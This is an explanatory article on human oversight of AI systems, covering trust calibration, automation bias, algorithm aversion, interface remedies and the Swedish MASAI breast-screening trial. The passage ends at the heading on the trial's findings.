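# Human oversight of AI systems that change, are uncertain or decide serious matters

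## What human oversight and trust mean, and why oversight is asked for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system, by people who can intervene, to make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a radiologist checking what a diagnostic program found in a scan, and an engineer reviewing a month of that program's results to see whether its accuracy is declining. The question of what such people can really do is older than AI. It arose with autopilots, power stations and chemical plants, wherever a machine took over the routine work and an operator stayed to watch it.

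Policymakers now commonly ask for human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, in which he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and allow human discretion. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems.

People usually ask for human oversight of AI systems for four reasons: the systems change after someone has approved them, their outputs are uncertain, somebody must answer for what they do, and their mistakes can do serious harm. Many people also hope that involving a human will make a system easier to trust. Whether the human makes the system safer is a separate question, because an overseer may reassure people without catching any mistakes, and the public may never hear of one who does the job very well.

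### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed framework so far. It grew out of a 2025 seminar and was written by twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They insist that oversight is "deliberate", meaning that an organisation has to assign a person to monitor a system and intervene, train them and give them a place in its procedures. A user who happens to spot a mistake does not count as an overseer.

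Oversight runs in a loop of four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist monitors the tool's outputs and notices one that looks wrong. She judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to reject the output, and changes the report. An overseer's decision to replace or reject a system's output is called an override. She could also decide to leave the output alone. In either case, she then returns to monitoring. If she cannot deal with the problem herself, she can escalate it by passing the case to someone with more time, skill or authority.

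Gaube and colleagues split oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person checks single outputs as they arise and can stop or change them, as the radiologist does. Systemic oversight means watching performance over many outputs and changing the system, as when a developer sees accuracy fall over several weeks and retrains the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal or contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer reads patient reports and orders the retraining. One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who overrides a report and also tells the developer that the tool keeps missing the same kind of bleed has done real-time oversight and contributed to systemic oversight.

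This is a wider definition than the field had two years earlier. Sterz and colleagues defined oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence it. They explicitly excluded monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions. The wider definition is more useful because some failures can't be seen by looking at one output at a time.

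Older vocabulary places people relative to a "loop" of decisions. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision. In common usage, a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces where these phrases came from and what ethical assumptions they carry. The terms "in" and "on" are of limited practical use because they mostly describe a person's position beside a single decision. They don't specify whether a team is watching the pattern across ten thousand decisions, or whether the person has the time and knowledge to do anything useful.

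Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy is the hardest level and the only one that takes into account the damage overseers can do. It requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately.

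### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system when misjudging it would have bad consequences. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They prefer to call trust an attitude, held "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", to distinguish it from the intentions and behaviour it can lead to. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow.

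Reliance means following a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves. Conversely, a caseworker with forty files to clear by evening may follow a risk score she thinks is poor. A survey of trust and a log of overrides therefore measure different things.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which leads people to use a system where they should not. Their example is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They call trust below that level distrust, which leads people to reject help they could have used, as when operators in some paper mills refused to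 use automated controllers and lost the benefit.

Calibration also involves what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. In several of the studies they reviewed, some people's trust changed a good deal when the automation got better or worse, while other people's hardly changed. People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily careless. In an experiment they cite by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

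More trust therefore makes things worse when a system deserves little of it. One form of miscalibrated trust is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. Many experiments have measured this bias, and it threatens most arrangements in which a person works with a machine.

### Why people ask for oversight

One argument for oversight is that a system's accuracy can change after approval. A regulator, hospital or company judges a system on evidence from one period, but the system is used in a later one. By then, patients, fraudsters, road layouts or the software itself may have changed. Drift is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that alters a system's accuracy after deployment. Because drift can make the original evidence out of date, somebody has to keep checking the system's accuracy.

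It is hard to dispute that somebody should watch a system that changes, but it is debatable whether that should be a person checking individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's error rate rises from 5% to 8% and that its reviewer catches 40% of errors. She used to catch two mistakes in every hundred cases, and now she catches about three. She would have to keep careful count to notice, and most people with a queue of cases don't. The argument from change therefore supports systemic oversight well, but it gives much weaker support to the more familiar practice of having a person sign off each decision.

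Uncertainty is another reason for oversight. An AI system's output may be wrong, and the system will meet cases unlike those used to develop it. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that people are better at judging single or unusual cases, and at considering ethics and social norms. If so, it makes sense for the system to handle the cases it handles well and for a person to handle the rest. They describe conformal prediction, a technique that divides the work this way with some rigour. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A single answer is accepted automatically; if there are several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose only from the set were more accurate.

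All this depends on the system signalling uncertainty where it really exists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts reliable handover among the myths of automated decision-making. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits or the complexity of the real world, so they may keep control when they should hand it over. The danger is that a system produces a wrong output with high confidence, so the case never reaches a human. Even the guarantee behind conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it up, and drift breaks that assumption. This argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that a given system's uncertainty estimates are high in the cases it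 gets wrong.

People also ask for oversight so that someone can be held accountable. Somebody who has lost a benefit or a relative can demand an explanation from an official or a doctor and seek redress, but a model cannot be held accountable in this way. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that the behaviour of AI must ultimately trace back to people, and that human control at the critical stages gives a clear basis for dividing responsibility. They call this "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year, but it still has no agreed definition.

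Putting a name on a form can satisfy the demand for someone accountable without giving anyone control, which is a moral problem. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which shifts blame from designers and organisations to an individual scapegoat. People in that position seem to sense it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects overseers' responsibility, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had one. Accountability can also lead to worse decisions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because she could not explain rejecting it. Someone does need to be accountable, but it should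 be the right people, who may well be those who chose the system.

The last argument for oversight is that when a mistake can kill, imprison or impoverish someone, a second check is worthwhile even if it rarely finds anything. The EDPS (2026) checklist for human intervention calls for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where people's rights are in serious danger and lighter ones elsewhere. Liu and Xu would let AI act alone on routine tasks such as data entry and propose decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate. For surgical robots or weapons, they argue that AI should only assist while a human makes the final decision.

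But severe consequences make a working check more valuable without making it any more likely to work. High-stakes decisions often involve conditions, above all speed, that prevent effective oversight. They also tend to involve very reliable machines, and Sterz and colleagues observe that people stop watching reliable machines. Oversight is harder still for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools over many steps as well as producing text. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of several interacting agents, and that guardrails put in place before deployment may have to partly replace it. The argument from consequences therefore sometimes implies that nobody should deploy the system.

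### What an overseer needs

All four arguments depend on the assumption that the overseer can do the job. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues do not count what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which the organisation by default ignores whatever the overseer does.

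Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Time pressure reduces this knowledge, and so does seeing the system's answer first. For example, a judge who has read "high risk" beside a defendant's name tends to notice facts that fit that label. One remedy is to show the output only after the person has formed a view.

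Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails, but it would be odd to blame the watcher's character. Finally, fitting intentions are those that suit the role. An extreme example of someone who lacks them is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A much more ordinary example is a manager who must guard against unfair hiring but has also been told to invite only the candidates who look strongest on paper.

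Sterz and colleagues adopt the view that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This bears on the scapegoat problem, because an overseer whose organisation denies her power, knowledge or a fair chance to stay alert cannot prevent the harm and, for the same reason, does not deserve the blame. Neither the argument from consequences nor the argument from accountability supports such an arrangement.

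The conditions are deliberately vague about how much is enough, which Sterz and colleagues defend by arguing that contexts differ. This vagueness makes the conditions more useful for identifying a bad arrangement than for confirming a good one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) partly fills the gap by adding principles from the psychology of work, based on the idea that people oversee better when they can master the job and find their contribution meaningful.

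### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such conditions are so hard to keep. She observed that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the process. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. They give little thought to supporting those tasks.

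The tasks left to the operator are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a year monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target. She also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual control might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas an operator summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information. Conditions are also abnormal when she has to take over, so she needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

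Monitoring an automated system is also hard. According to vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms can help, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

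Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check that a machine is doing its job well when the machine is there because it does that job better than the operator. If the machine decides faster than the operator can and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only assess whether they look acceptable, using the judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

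She still saw a role for operators, and recommended that they take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She also recommended machines whose failures are obvious. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The most successful systems, which need a human least often, may need the largest investment in training. She also said that humans would stay partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems without them, which is a reason based on public acceptance rather than safety.

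Bainbridge's paper presents an argument rather than experimental results, and some parts apply to AI better than others. The half-hour limit applies to a person waiting for a rare event, such as a safety driver on an empty road. An official who reads thirty risk scores a day has regular work to do, so she is more likely to err through haste or deference. The points about skill and about checking a system that performs better than the person checking it apply better to AI. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma in current systems, where using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

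### When a reviewer makes things worse

Overseers miss errors, and they also overturn answers that were right. A simple formula puts both on one scale:

final error rate = AI error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) + AI success rate × share of right answers wrongly overturned

The first half counts the AI's mistakes that reviewers miss, and the second counts the mistakes that reviewers introduce. This split fits how Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring, as a signal detection task in which a person weighs cues until intervention seems warranted. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually catch more errors but also spoil more good answers.

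Adding a human reviewer can increase the number of errors. In an invented example, an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 50 wrong and the reviewer catches 20 of them, leaving 30. She also overturns 28.5 of the 950 right answers on average. The total is 58.5 errors, or 5.85%, compared with 5% without a reviewer.

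She did not have to be careless for this to happen. The AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by nineteen to one, so overriding a small share of the right answers can add more errors than she removes by catching a respectable share of the wrong ones. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 14.4%. With one that is wrong 1% of the time, she would raise it to about 3.6%. She would break even with an AI that is wrong about 7% of the time. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony that as the machine improves, the person checking it has to improve too, just to avoid adding errors.

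Which cases the reviewer sees also matters. Suppose a tenth of the cases contains half of the AI's errors, and she reviews only that tenth. She then catches 10 of the 25 errors there and changes about 2 right answers to wrong ones, so the overall error rate falls to roughly 4.2%. The gain depends on picking the right tenth, which again raises the question of whether the system's uncertainty is reliable.

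The formula treats every caught error as corrected. This holds when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. But a reviewer who catches a wrong diagnosis or a faulty piece of code may replace it with another wrong answer. If she corrected only half of the errors she caught, the 5.85% would become 6.85%.

It also counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true in practice. A missed cancer, for example, is worse than a needless second scan. In the first example the reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those she adds.

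## Experiments on whether people notice when an AI is wrong

A human reviewer improves on an AI only if she catches enough of its errors without changing too many of its right answers. Researchers can measure both by giving people a task with known answers, showing them an AI's suggestion and recording what they decide. Comparing these people with others who work unaided shows whether the AI helps them. A harder test compares them with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. This is the relevant test for an organisation thinking of adding a human to a system that already works well.

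### Pooled results

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, all of which gave scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. They converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. This puts measures as different as diagnostic accuracy and text quality on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

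Across 370 effect sizes from the experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, by an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's 73% accuracy the same across several tasks. People classifying pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so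 they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. As in Bainbridge's irony, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. It did better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true difference could be zero. Overseeing single outputs mostly means accepting or rejecting them, so it resembles the tasks where the combination did worse. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments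 assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the results for any particular tool. The average also covers only what the experimenters measured, usually accuracy or quality. An organisation may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a human in charge even if decisions become somewhat less accurate.

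Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This doesn't show that the loss has grown, because the confidence intervals overlap and the loss falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of the recent studies whether adding the person was worthwhile.

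AI agents did nearly all the work on this update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and called this a sanity check. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on which papers to include.

There is still very little pooled evidence on doctors who use language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could combine diagnostic accuracy results from only two. They estimated that doctors with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right as doctors alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with AI making doctors either much more or much less accurate.

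### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, a risk that companies must address under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, takes two forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a pooled analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

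In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

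| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than not after a wrong suggestion. If we put these figures into the error-rate formula from the previous section, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 (30%), very experienced readers would be wrong on about 29% of mammograms, hardly better than the supposed AI alone, and inexperienced readers would do worse than it, at about 38%.

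The experiment does not show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experiment compared each radiologist with herself, and the review describes this as a strength. But because every mammogram came with a suggestion, we can't tell how much of the gap arose because wrong suggestions hurt and how much because right ones helped.

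In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people to predict what criminal defendants would do if a court released them before trial. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the estimate of a risk assessment, an algorithm that Green and Chen had built to resemble those in American courts. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew what had happened.

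They scored each prediction as follows:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A fully confident prediction scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and a prediction of 50% scores 0.75 either way. People without the algorithm's estimate averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the algorithm alone averaged 0.807. People without the estimate wrongly rated 17.7% of compliant defendants as likely violators, compared with 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the algorithm alone. As in the pooled results, people did better with the advice but would have done better still by simply following it.

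The scores also show how hard the task is. About 30% of released defendants in the full data violated the terms of their release. If that rate held for the defendants in the experiment, someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the people who had help did.

Participants were also bad at judging accuracy, both their own and the algorithm's. The more confident they said they were, the worse they had done. The algorithm did very well on the 25 defendants some participants saw and badly on the 25 others saw, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its performance. Green and Chen conclude that it is unrealistic to defend risk assessments on the grounds that judges can tell when to rely on them.

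Human review also introduced a racial difference. The algorithm did not use race, but the profiles mentioned it because a judge would know a defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimate, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They also went above the algorithm's estimate in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen trace this second difference to details such as prior convictions, which were more common among black defendants. The algorithm had already counted these details, so participants in effect counted them twice.

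### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake. They tend to tolerate errors less from an algorithm than from another person, which is called algorithm aversion, and to stop following a system they have seen fail even when it is still more accurate than they are. One mistake can have this effect because people see the mistake but not the error rate. A doctor who remembers a tool's one absurd diagnosis may not remember the forty ordinary cases it got right, or compare its record with her own.

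Overrides of good advice can easily outnumber overrides of bad advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice. But because right advice was three times as common, about two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. Algorithm aversion may not explain all of these overrides, since some people may simply prefer their own first answer.

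Professionals reject algorithmic advice too. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. Green and Chen recount that the assessments recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its old level. The judges may have had reasons other than distrust of algorithms, since they can expect more public criticism for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than for detaining one needlessly.

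Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong advice, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject right advice, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious trades one error for the other. Reviewers need to be better at telling right advice from wrong, and very few remedies have clearly improved that ability.

### Remedies in the interface

Explanations can help a person check an AI's answer instead of guessing whether to trust it, but only if checking takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which people check when the explanation makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A box around a suspicious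 spot on a scan probably makes checking easy enough, because a radiologist can look at the spot, though it won't help her find a tumour that the tool missed. An official given a list of the factors behind a risk score still has to work out the risk herself, so the list probably doesn't make checking easier than doing the task alone.

Detailed explanations can lead people to follow an AI more without making them better at recognising its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared simpler interfaces with richer ones that gave more detailed advice and explanations. People followed 67.8% of correct advice with the simplest interface and 77.4% with a much richer one, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, their overall accuracy would have risen from about 62% to 67%, still below the AI's 75%.

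The pooled analyses appear to conflict. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, though they call this result exploratory. The conflict may arise because an explanation can raise scores just by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. That is useful to someone who wants help with a task, but it may lead an overseer to catch fewer errors.

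Displaying the AI's confidence is easy and could, in principle, let a reviewer concentrate on doubtful cases. According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society that publishes *Radiology*, Dratsch's team proposed showing the probability of each output as one of several remedies. The best evidence on whether this helps is discouraging but indirect. In the 2024 pooled analysis, experiments that displayed confidence did not produce significantly better results than those that didn't. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from a good display. The main drawback is that when a system is confidently wrong, the display steers the reviewer away from the errors she most needs to see.

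Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's answer. Someone who has already committed to a view is less likely to interpret the evidence to fit the AI's suggestion, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions.

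In a second experiment in 2019, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's estimate (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). They had 1,156 people predict the behaviour of defendants and 732 predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Some saw the estimate alongside the case, some saw it with an explanation, and some found it already filled in as the default answer. Others made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and predicted again. This last group made the most accurate predictions on both tasks. But no group, including this one, adjusted its reliance to how accurate the algorithm was. Predicting twice for every case would also be a serious burden for anyone with a long queue.

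Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared designs for people checking an AI's writing plans and drafts. Participants in the "Assumptions" group missed errors least often and those in the "WhatIf" group most often. The difference was fairly small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), and no other pair of designs differed significantly.

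In medicine, however, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which the health-information forum HIFA posted as *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. One possible reason is that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis resist good advice as well as bad. If the AI is usually right, they could lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by catching extra errors. Asking doctors for their own answer first may still be sensible where missing an AI error would be much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

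Slowing the decision, for example by making people wait before they can accept an output, should give them time to look for contrary evidence. The main argument for this is that people in a hurry take mental shortcuts, and the *International AI Safety Report* calls the human preference for shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. But *Stuck on Suggestions* describes conflicting findings on time pressure and suggests that its influence depends on the task. There is no good basis for estimating the size of the benefit, and a 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to the day. A delay seems unlikely to help a reviewer who has nothing further to check.

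Training with known errors would show people where a system fails before they rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. This might have mattered in the radiology experiment, where the ten practice cases contained no errors. The closest test of such training, in Green and Chen's second experiment, had a disappointing result. One group learned the actual outcome after each prediction, and it was the only group with access to the algorithm that did not reliably outperform people working without it.

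Part of the reason may be that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If an algorithm gives a defendant a 30% risk and he is then arrested, the estimate may still be right, because three in ten such defendants should violate their terms. A participant who treats the arrest as a failure may start to ignore good estimates, in which case the training itself would have caused algorithm aversion. Training with known errors should work better where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as with a missed fracture, but somebody has to collect such cases and keep them up to date as the system changes. Green and Chen note that this kind of immediate feedback would not be available in practice for bail decisions and lending.

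### From hired participants to professionals

Many of these experiments used people who had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. A person who earns more by finishing quickly has little reason to check an AI's advice carefully. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies that used experts in this way found much weaker evidence of bias.

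Other comparisons also suggest that the choice of participants matters. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

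Professionals can also miss an AI's errors. The radiologists were doing a familiar task, and most of them still erred when the AI's suggestion was wrong. No patient would suffer from a mistake in the experiment. A professional at work has more reason to be careful, but she also has more cases, more interruptions and perhaps a manager who wants the queue cleared.

The AI also makes errors far more often in short experiments than a good system would in practice. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main radiology cases and in 25% of the trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. An overseer who sees one error a month risks the lapses of attention and loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which an experiment with 25 or 40 cases cannot measure.

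Even trials with real officials can mislead if researchers assume that each decision is independent of the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge whose response to the next risk score depends on the scores she has already seen. If many of them were "high risk", for example, she may reach the limit on how many people she can detain. The effect that researchers measure then depends on which cases come with a score. The paper relies on data from a single trial with judges, the only such experiment for which its authors could find full public results.

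Field experiments can measure outcomes that matter more than agreement with an AI. In *Better Together?* (2025), child-protection workers looked up a risk score for each referral but could see one only for cases in the intervention group. The researchers compared harm to the children in the two groups and report that the tool reduced racial disparities among children with low risk scores, whereas Green and Chen's hired participants responded to risk scores in ways that disadvantaged black defendants. The tasks differ too much for one result to refute the other, but a court or child-protection agency would be unwise to assume that its own staff will behave like people on Mechanical Turk.

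## Breast screening in Sweden, where an AI score decides how many doctors read a scan

Sweden's screening programme invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, because a single reader misses more cancers. This takes a lot of specialist time to find cancer in about five women per thousand, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

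The trial applied the argument from uncertainty by concentrating doctors' attention on the cases that the AI could not settle. The AI's score measures risk, but it also indicates uncertainty, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer even among the mammograms with the highest scores. A high score therefore leaves the diagnosis uncertain, while a low score means that cancer is very unlikely by the AI's estimate.

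### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Software randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or to a control group, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not.

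In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software failed for 342 women, so two radiologists read their mammograms as usual.

According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the radiologist could see the score from the start. She first read the images without the program's marks on suspicious areas, then switched the marks on if the score was 8 or more. She could clear the woman, recall her for further tests or refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For roughly the top 1% of scores, her instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

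Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI score early, although this seems to invite automation bias. They reasoned that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is rare among low scores, and would examine high-scoring scans more carefully if they knew that it is common among them.

### What the trial found

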